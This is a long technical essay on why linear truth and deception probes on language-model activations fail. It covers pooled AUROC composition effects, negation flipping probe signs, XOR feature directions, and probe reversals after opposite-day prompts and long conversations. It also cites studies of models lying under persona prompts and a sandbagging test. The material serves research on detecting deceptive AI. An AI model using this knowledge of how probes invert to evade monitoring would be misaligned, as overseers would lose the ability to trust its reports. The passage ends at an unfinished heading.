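The difference of means changes sign at a share of two thirds, but the pooled AUROC crosses 0.5 at 68% because it depends on ranks rather than averages. Even at 50%, the pooled AUROC is well above the 0.08 within each stratum. Balancing the shares removes the effect of composition on the difference of means, but half of the pairs in the AUROC still compare inputs from different strata. The probe almost always ranks these pairs correctly when the deceptive input comes from one stratum and incorrectly when it comes from the other, so together they move the pooled AUROC towards 0.5.

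A probe refitted on the balanced file would get w = −1, which is the right sign. Its AUROC would be 0.92 in each stratum and 0.71 on the whole file. A developer who compared whole-file AUROCs would therefore prefer the first probe, which scored 0.82 on its own file.

Some medical imaging researchers test their classifiers on several mixtures for this reason. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports results on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images have combinations of label and confounder that were rare in training. The constructed probe would score 0.82 on its original mixture, 0.29 on a balanced one, and 0.02 on an inverted one with the 90/10 proportions reversed.

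A real lie-detection dataset has an even more lopsided mixture. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The characters gave all the false answers and the assistant gave all the true ones. In the notation above, a is 1 and b is 0 for the persona stratum, so every pair in the AUROC compares answers from different strata. The researchers then placed both answers to each question after the same persona prompt, which leaves only pairs within a stratum. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC of a probe trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did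 you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

The prompt may not explain the whole drop. The model would be unlikely to produce a true answer when speaking as a flat-earther, and such an answer disobeys the prompt, so a probe that partly tracks likelihood or obedience would also fail. Not every probe dropped this much. A probe whose training data paired true and false answers to identical prompts went only from 0.906 to 0.901. The researchers' own probe, trained partly on questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, scored 0.980 and 0.976.

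### From one number to thousands

When each activation is a single number, linear probes can differ only in sign, so logistic regression would make the same mistake as the difference of means. Activations with thousands of numbers allow many directions, and differences in class proportions between strata are not enough on their own to invert the ranking in every stratum.

Both decompositions still hold, with d_s and m_s now vectors. If the two strata share the same class difference d, and g is the vector from the midpoint of question answering to the midpoint of persona dialogues, the fitted direction is

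w = d + 0.8 g.

The probe ranks lies above honest answers within a stratum if w · d is positive. It inverts if 0.8 g · d is below −|d|², or equivalently if

cos θ < −|d| / (0.8 |g|),

where θ is the angle between g and d. If g is three times as long as d, as in the example, the cosine must be below −0.42. On a single axis it was −1. Two random directions among 8,192 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size, so a chance overlap would invert the probe only if the strata lay over a hundred times further apart than lies and honest answers.

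Activations are far from random, though, and they vary much more along some directions than others. In one layer of a Llama model, *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports about 6,700 times as much variance along the largest principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most) as along the paper's best direction for a person's year of birth. A difference in format along a direction like that first one could outweigh a difference in honesty. The meaning of a direction may also depend on a second feature, such as whether a statement contains a negation, in which case the strata don't share a single d.

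Adding a second number shows how the fitting method matters. This number averages +0.5 for lies and −0.5 for honest answers in both strata, also has a standard deviation of 0.5, and is independent of the first number within each stratum and class. The shares are again 90% and 10%.

| Direction | Weights on the two numbers | AUROC in each stratum | Pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | (1.4, 1.0) | 0.37 | 0.88 |
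| Least squares | (1.3, 4.0) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Second number only | (0, 1) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Best within strata | (−1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The difference of means still inverts, but least squares, which fits the labels by ordinary regression, has the right sign everywhere. It divides each difference in means by that number's variance within the classes, which is 1.06 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. The first number varies more because each class mixes two distant strata. Logistic regression can also find a direction with the right sign, since it too adjusts for how the numbers vary. But someone choosing by pooled AUROC would prefer the least-squares direction to one that is better in both strata, and would reject the best direction as inverted.

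Most developers also add a penalty on large weights. For ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the sum of the squared weights, the direction in this example is proportional to

(1.4 / (1.06 + λ/n), 1.0 / (0.25 + λ/n)),

where n is the number of examples. As the penalty grows, the variances matter less and the direction turns towards the difference of means. Once λ/n exceeds about 1.8, the probe ranks both strata backwards. A logistic probe with a very heavy penalty approaches the same direction.

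Weaker penalties aren't necessarily safer. Emneby and colleagues found that unpenalised regression put most of its weight on low-variance directions that the model did not use. Changing the activations along those directions had almost no effect on the output, whereas changing them along the directions found with a moderate penalty did. In the two-number example, the useful feature has the smaller variance. If the format difference were small and consistent instead, a penalty could help suppress it.

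A classifier also may not learn to rely on a perfect feature when one exists. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number equalled the label. Another, ten times larger, agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on data where the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the large number to classify the 90% of training examples where it matched the label, and memorised the noise in the rest.

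Puli and colleagues prove that the cause is logistic regression's tendency towards the widest margin, since a large feature achieves a given margin with smaller weights. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a similar result for probes. Even if a concept's own features separate the classes perfectly, a widest-margin probe also puts weight on a correlated feature that separates the examples nearest the boundary.

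Neither result implies that the probe will invert within strata. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the large number can't reorder examples that share its value. It shifts all their scores together, which makes a fixed cut-off unreliable and reverses the pooled result when the mixture flips. The constructed probe does invert within strata, because the number that identifies persona dialogues also encodes honesty with the opposite sign.

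Some evidence suggests that better directions for detecting deception exist and that ordinary training misses them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a penalised logistic probe on role-play transcripts from a small Llama model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.61 on a test of deliberate underperformance. Restricting the same training data to about 14 well-chosen principal components raised the AUROC to 0.83. The researchers needed labelled examples from the new task to choose the components, so a developer without such labels could not repeat this step.

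### Why a random split passes the probe

The usual safeguard is to test the probe on a random held-out part of the data. This reveals whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but it can't expose the constructed probe's failure within each group. Apart from chance variation, a random fifth of the file has the same 90% and 10% shares and the same distributions inside each stratum. Every term in the AUROC table therefore has the same expected value in both parts, and the held-out AUROC will also be about 0.82. Repeating the split or collecting more data from the same sources only makes that figure more precise. The classifier of Puli and colleagues would also pass a held-out test. It got about 90% of the majority and 30% of the exceptions right on new data, which averages to 84% if the mixture stays the same.

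Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, documented the problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. The held-out AUROC was 0.931 for the two sites combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health. At the third system, in Indiana, it was 0.815.

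Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia, so 73% of the pairs compared a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai with one without it at the NIH. With these shares, the decomposition gives an AUC of 0.857 for a score based only on the hospital. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a score on their test set. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

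They also tested the effect of composition directly by drawing new samples of 20,000 patients, half from each site, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia fixed and varying only how the cases were divided between the sites. Compared with an even division, a roughly tenfold difference in rates improved the held-out result on the two sites but not the result on Indiana.

The network never ranked patients backwards at either hospital, so its accuracy was inflated but its ranking was not inverted. The split would not have revealed an inversion either, because it tests the probe only on the mixture it was trained on. Deception probes can show a similar gap between held-out and new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a logistic probe that read the last token scored 0.996 on held-out examples of its training data and 0.571 on two other deception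 datasets pooled together. That pooled figure again mixes comparisons within and between datasets, so we can't tell from it alone whether the probe was weak on both or inverted on one.

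## True statements and their negations

The X-ray network was trained on images from both hospitals, but truth probes are often applied to a kind of sentence that was missing from their training data. The best-studied example is negation. A statement's polarity is affirmative if it asserts something ("Paris is in France") and negated if a "not" denies it ("Paris is not in France"). Inserting "not" swaps the truth value and changes little else, so researchers can negate the statements in a labelled dataset to create a second stratum about the same facts.

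### Worse than guessing

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of truth probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. The training statements covered six subjects, such as animals and inventions, and the test statements came from a seventh. Few of the original statements contained a "not", so the researchers wrote negated versions of the scientific facts and the statements about companies. About half of these negated versions were true.

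| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 57% | 63% | 60% |

When the probe was trained without negations, its accuracy on negated statements was below 50% in five of six cases. Where accuracy was 37%, the probe labelled more of the false negations than of the true ones as true. A badly placed cut-off can't explain accuracy below 50%, because if true statements tended to score higher than false ones, even the worst cut-off would get half of a balanced test right.

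For the wider training, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negations from the other subject. To test on negated facts, for example, they trained on all seven affirmative datasets and 550 negated statements about companies. The training data covered every fact in the test and included hundreds of sentences with "not", yet the probe did little better than chance.

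They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. One feature they suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that feature would label every negated statement false and get 50% right, so it can't explain an accuracy of 37%. The probe must have learned a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears.

A method without truth labels fared no better. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes pairs made of a statement and its negation. It looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻, read as probabilities of truth, minimise the average of

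(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the CCS loss makes the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Both a probe for truth and a probe for the word "not" satisfy these terms. In the last layer of LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy on truth was 55%. They had centred and rescaled the two kinds of sentence separately to hide the difference, but a probe with a hidden layer could still find it. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later showed in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the second term also draws CCS towards the directions along which activations vary most, whatever those directions represent.

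### A feature that changes sides

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of short statements about where cities are, which of two numbers is larger and what Spanish words mean, using the two directions of greatest variance. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the same line with the true and false ends swapped. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. The city statements and their negations changed similarly across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. They separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction in later layers.

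Their explanation involves a feature f⁺ that correlates with truth in both datasets and a feature f⁻ that correlates with truth in one and falsehood in the other. For the cities, f⁺ could be truth and f⁻ the close association between a city and its country, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. If the activations vary much more along f⁻ than along f⁺, true and false statements appear to separate in opposite directions in the two datasets. If f⁺ dominates, the directions align, and if both features vary a lot, the directions look roughly perpendicular. For the number statements, a natural candidate for f⁻ is whether the first number is larger.

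A sentence's probability behaves much like f⁻. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probability correlated with truth at +0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were +0.95 and −0.89. The model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of non-factual text. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements and worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

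If f⁻ is responsible, training on statements together with their opposites should cancel its influence, and doing so did improve transfer to other datasets. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements helped even on sentences of quite different form. A second test gave mixed results. The researchers added the probe direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far this pushed the model towards calling them true, from 0 for no effect to 1 for as much confidence as it has in true statements. For difference-of-means probes on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements about cities to the fitting data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for the drop.

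### Two directions for truth

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that truth is universal across polarity but takes up two directions instead of one. Their model writes the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

plus noise. Here μ is the mean of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P separates them too, but the wrong way round for negations.

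The table lists the four kinds of statement. Its last column gives each kind's score, measured from μ, on the probe w = t_G + t_P, where t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5.

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation minus μ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P | −3.25 |
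| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P | 1.25 |

The product τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the statement contains "not". So t_P corresponds to Marks and Tegmark's close association, and t_G to truth.

A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative statements subtracts the second row from the first and gets 2(t_G + t_P), which has the same direction as w. Among negations, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones is

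w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The two cross terms cancel whatever the angle between the directions, so the sign depends only on which direction is longer. If the noise is the same for true and false statements, the probe inverts on negations exactly when t_P is longer than t_G. The condition also holds for linear discriminant analysis if each length is measured relative to the noise. In the example, the difference is 2(1 − 2.25) = −2.5.

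The probe still inverts when half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated statements are true, because the difference in activations between true and false statements changes between the two groups. The inversion therefore does not depend on the composition effect in the constructed deception probe.

### How many negations are enough?

Suppose a developer fits one probe on both polarities, with a share q of affirmative statements and equal numbers of true and false ones in each polarity. The difference of means then points along

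w = t_G + (2q − 1) t_P.

When the two polarities are equally common, t_P cancels. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the probe's sign on negations is the sign of |t_G|² − (2q − 1)|t_P|². With |t_G| = 1 and |t_P| = 1.5, this equals 1 − 2.25(2q − 1), which is negative when q exceeds 13/18, or about 72%. The next table assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the same μ for both polarities.

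| Affirmative share | AUROC on affirmatives | AUROC on negations | Pooled AUROC on the same mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The balanced probe and a probe that inverts on a fifth of its data both have a pooled AUROC of 0.92. A developer who didn't record polarity would have no reason to prefer the balanced one.

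A least-squares probe tolerates more imbalance because it accounts for how much t_P scatters within each class when the polarities mix. In this example, it inverts only above about 90% affirmatives. Levinstein and Herrmann's wider training exceeded even that level. For their test on negated facts, the training data contained 550 negations and some 16,000 affirmative statements, so about 97% were affirmative. Their probes were nonlinear, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but it makes their disappointing improvement less surprising.

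Bürger and colleagues built a probe that needs a polarity label as well as a truth label for each training statement. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), training centres the activations, uses least squares to find a truth direction, and uses logistic regression to find a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. The probe then combines the projections onto both directions into one score. After their persona tests, von Klinski and colleagues, who include Bürger, recommend the same precaution more generally, asking for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

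### Measuring the two directions

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fits the inversion condition well. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in the four forms above and measured the truth direction separately for affirmative and negated statements at layer 14. The cosine between the two directions was −0.415. Their dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|² up to a positive factor, so a negative cosine already means that t_P is longer than t_G. If the affirmative and negated directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G, close to the 1.5 in the worked example.

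The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated facts, so the model did represent their truth.

Vicidomini then mixed true/false pairs of both polarities and, without using the polarity labels, looked for the direction along which the members of a pair differ most. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The two-direction model predicts this because the longer direction accounts for more of the differences in a balanced mixture. A method that looks for the most prominent contrast would therefore return t_P, which ranks affirmatives correctly and negations backwards. Schouten and Bloem also report that truth and polarity share a subspace, which they found using a version of CCS that looks for a strong contrast between the members of a pair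 relative to what they have in common.

### Which model, and which layer

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argued that the inconsistency lies in the language models, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probing methods. Bao and colleagues fitted four kinds of probe, including difference of means and logistic regression, on affirmative statements about six topics. They then tested the probes on the negated versions and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

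| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made almost no difference in the 13-billion-parameter chat model and larger models. Bao and colleagues therefore left Bürger's two-direction probe out of their comparison, because it has nothing to correct once the affirmative and general truth directions agree. When they did try it on yes/no questions about short texts, its outputs resembled those of a difference-of-means probe.

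An AUROC of 0.5 is a low threshold for success, and counting successes doesn't distinguish a topic at 0.45 from one near 0. The ranking of models also depends on the single layer chosen for each. The researchers used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of that instruction-tuned model. From layer 4 onwards, a logistic probe fitted on 1,116 affirmative city statements was almost perfect on other affirmative statements. Its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it began to rank them correctly in the middle layers.

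The lengths of the two directions changed at about the same depth. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If these shares are proportional to squared length, t_P was nearly twice as long. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and after that t_G's share became the larger as t_P's shrank. Bürger and colleagues had based their account on layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard it as describing a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of truth directions. Bao and colleagues took their readings within a layer of layer 12, so their four successes out of six may partly reflect the same intermediate stage.

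This makes it hard to rank models by consistency without comparing them at several depths. Reading a late layer does not reliably solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes fell below chance in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, although they used an older model and a different kind of probe, and read activations at the last word instead of the full stop.

Features of wording other than polarity also matter. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple city facts, negated city facts and pairs joined by "and" became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes fitted without the question lost much of their accuracy on affirmative and negated city facts at certain layers.

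### A property that never varies in training

Polarity affects the fit even in a training set without negations, where it is constant and so has no correlation with truth. This happens because t_P carries a combination of polarity and truth that is identical to truth within affirmative statements.

A statement about whether a city is in a country is true when exactly one of two conditions holds: it contains a "not", or its city and country belong together. This relationship is called an exclusive or (XOR). "Paris is not in Japan" is true because it meets only the first condition, and "Paris is in France" is true because it meets only the second. A statement that meets both conditions or neither is false.

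More generally, let a be the feature a probe should detect and b any other property that is off throughout training. If the model has a direction v for a and another direction x for "a XOR b", the two features are identical on the training data, and a difference-of-means probe learns v + x. When b is on, "a XOR b" becomes the opposite of a, and the probe's class difference has the sign of |v|² − |x|². When b is polarity, v and x are the earlier t_G and t_P. The speaker's role can also serve as b, as a later section on allies and rivals explains.

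The mechanism matters more if models represent XORs they have no use for, and an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B suggests that they do. The experiment paired the city statements with their negations and put "Alice:" in front of half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 could classify held-out sentences almost perfectly by whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains a not" was true, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. It could still do so after affirmative and negated sentences were centred separately, which prevents a linear probe from reading "contains a not" itself. Other arbitrary pairs of features, such as whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana", gave similar results.

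A large network doesn't produce such combinations automatically. After the model's weights were randomly shuffled, linear probes could still detect the name and the "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two didn't exceed the 75% that a simple "or" achieves. The combinations may arise because features compete for the same attention heads, so the model encodes each a little differently when the other is present. A linear probe could detect that difference even if the model doesn't use it.

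If XOR directions were as long as feature directions (|x| = |v|), probes should rarely work on new data. Any new text differs from the training set in some property that was constant there, such as its subject or the speaker's name. One such change would reduce the class difference to zero and the accuracy to 50%. Changing two such properties would reverse the probe's predictions.

In practice, probes often do carry over, probably because basic features vary more than arbitrary combinations of them. In the same experiment, a truth probe fitted on sentences starting with "Alice:" worked well on those starting with "Bob:", but one fitted on affirmative sentences did much worse on negated ones. The presence of "not" lay along the direction of greatest variance and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

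The condition depends on squared length, so weak combinations are fairly harmless. If all the directions are at right angles and each XOR direction is 0.3 times as long as v, then with one XOR direction in the probe, a change in its property lowers the class difference from |v|² + |x|² = 1.09|v|² to |v|² − |x|² = 0.91|v|² (leaving out a common factor of 2), a reduction of about 17%. It would take at least twelve such changes at once to invert the probe. But a model has to work out the association between a city and its country to judge the statement, so this feature is plausibly strong in early layers and fades once the model has combined it with the "not".

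### Scoring a statement against its negation

The two-direction model also suggests a way to check a probe without truth labels, which is to compare the signs of its scores for a statement and its negation. A probe with t_P longer than t_G gives both the same sign, even though they can't both be true. In the table of four statements, the probe gives positive scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" and negative scores to both statements about Japan.

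Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned this idea into two measures. They used pairs of harmful and safe sentences, some of which differed only by a "not", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A CCS probe then gave every pair four outputs: p⁺ and p⁻ for the safe sentence with "Yes" and "No", and r⁺ and r⁻ for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

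CI = p⁺ r⁺ + p⁻ r⁻.

Let p⁺ and r⁺ be the probe's "Yes" outputs for a statement and its negation, with "No" outputs 1 − p⁺ and 1 − r⁺. The sum p⁺r⁺ + (1 − p⁺)(1 − r⁺) is high when the probe accepts both sentences or rejects both. It is 0.77 when p⁺ = 0.85 and r⁺ = 0.88, and 0.20 when p⁺ = 0.92 and r⁺ = 0.14.

Their other measure, polar consistency, is

PC = ½[(p⁺ − r⁻)² + (p⁻ − r⁺)²] × sign(p⁺ − r⁺) × sign(r⁻ − p⁻).

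Ideally, a probe accepts the safe sentence as strongly as it rejects the harmful one, which makes the squared terms small. Sadiekh and colleagues expect PC to be negative when a probe accepts or rejects both sentences, but it can't be negative if the outputs for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, as CCS trains them to. The two signs are then always equal, and PC reduces to (p⁺ + r⁺ − 1)², which is +0.53 for 0.85 and 0.88. A large positive value can therefore indicate a contradiction, and a value near zero can come from a good probe or from one that outputs 0.5 for everything.

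Both measures also score a probe and its inverse the same. Replacing every output p with 1 − p never changes PC, and it leaves CI unchanged when "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe that consistently prefers the harmful sentences scores the same as one that consistently prefers the safe ones, so finding the overall sign still takes some labelled examples. CI can, however, reveal a probe whose sign depends on polarity, provided that each pair consists of a statement and its real negation.

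Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models behaved more consistently across polarity, and larger ones separated harmful from safe sentences more accurately. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated the two kinds of sentence well, as they should if the probe depended on what "not" means. Scores did not drop in this way in models without a stable separation.

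## Opposite day and long conversations

A probe's ranking can also reverse when only the text before a statement changes. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a factuality probe to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model, and tracked the probe's scores on fixed sets of questions as conversations went on.

### Both answers to every question

The questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A language model wrote them and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. After the researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand, "Yes" and "No" were the factual answer equally often. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Other sets covered the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

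Each question appeared once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", and the probe took the activation at the answer token as input. This gives a score for both answers, including one the model would never have chosen, whereas the position just before the answer has only one activation per question. The probe's direction came from a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on 90% of the generic questions.

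Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin score adds up the differences over a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher on average.

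Each difference compares two answers to the same question, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels, including the topic and the constant b. If part of the direction detects the word "Yes", it adds to the difference where "Yes" is factual and subtracts the same amount where "No" is, so it cancels over a balanced set. However, the margin is the sum of these differences, so a few questions with large differences can outweigh many with small ones.

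### The opposite-day flip

The first test uses a three-turn conversation. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answers. In the two examples that follow, the model claims that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

The probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out science questions when nothing came before the questions. The announcement weakened the separation considerably, and the two examples reversed it. A probe for ethics, fitted on yes/no questions about right and wrong, reversed too. Both reversals also appeared, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

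Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model is expected to give. Without the opposite-day prompt, the expected answer is the factual one, so the two labels matched throughout the training data and the probe could have learned either. In the previous section's terms, opposite day is a property that was off throughout training, and "factual XOR opposite day" is the expected answer. The flip means this feature influenced the score more than factuality did.

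They therefore refitted the probe on the generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling each answer by whether it was factually true. A direction that followed the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day half of this training data. The experiments on longer conversations use the refitted direction.

### Consciousness and chakras

One of these conversations, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma did not produce either conversation, but the researchers placed the text in its context as if it had and tested the questions after each turn.

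The margins for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. The margins for questions about consciousness and chakras became negative, so the answers labelled factual scored lower than their opposites. The original direction, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results. Gemma's own answers changed along with the scores, as the percentages of factual answers show.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
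| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Questions about a model's consciousness may not have known answers. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its questions are less ambiguous. But the reversal doesn't depend on the labels being correct. If every label in the consciousness set were wrong, the margin would still change sign, from negative to positive.

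The stability of the generic questions may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well a probe there classified held-out generic questions after these same conversations. That choice favours layers where such questions are stable. But the pattern was much the same in every layer from about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first became readable.

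### What a pooled score would show

Suppose a test contains 80 generic questions and 20 about the conversation's topic. Suppose also that the probe scores factual answers to the generic questions 2 and non-factual ones −2. On the other 20 questions, it scores factual answers −s and non-factual ones s, where s is positive, so it ranks the non-factual answer above the factual one each time.

| s | Average margin per question | Pooled AUROC | AUROC, generic | AUROC, conversation |
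| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.4 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the evaluator would conclude from the AUROC of 0.96 that the probe still worked after the conversation. Only 4% of the pairs compare two answers on the conversation's topic. The 32% that compare an answer on that topic with a generic answer are all ranked correctly, because the generic answers score further from zero. In the second row, the conversation's answers score further from zero, and all the mixed pairs are ranked incorrectly. The third row shows that a pooled margin and a pooled AUROC can indicate opposite signs.

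This is a qualitative interaction, visible only when the two kinds of question are scored separately. Lampinen and colleagues were able to plot them separately because they had written each set for a purpose. Uneven class shares don't contribute to it, because every question supplies one factual and one non-factual answer.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

The researchers used several variations to narrow down the cause of the change. They tested whether it came from replaying someone else's text by holding the consciousness conversation again with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as Gemma's replies allowed. The margins changed in much the same way.

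In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. In a third test, the researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakra questions moved much of the way back, but not above zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

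Fiction changed the scores much less than the conversations had. The user asked for a story, the model wrote one, and the researchers then tested questions related to it. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and that shares the tested model's name, had somewhat more.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change. The smallest model may simply make less use of long texts, so this isn't clear evidence about the effect of size itself. The comparison could not extend to Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation.

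Contrast-consistent search, the method from the previous section that uses no truth labels, was less stable than logistic regression. Of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. This filter also fixed the sign of each probe, which the method itself doesn't determine. Most of these runs did better than chance on consciousness and chakra questions asked on their own. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance on these questions, and many fell below chance on generic questions too.

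Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. They fitted a new direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer is "Yes". Adding it made Gemma answer "Yes" more often to the chakra questions when there was no earlier text, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, its effect had the same sign before and after the conversation, so a developer who had tested the intervention only on those questions would have had no warning of the reversal.

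### A probe for the instructed answer

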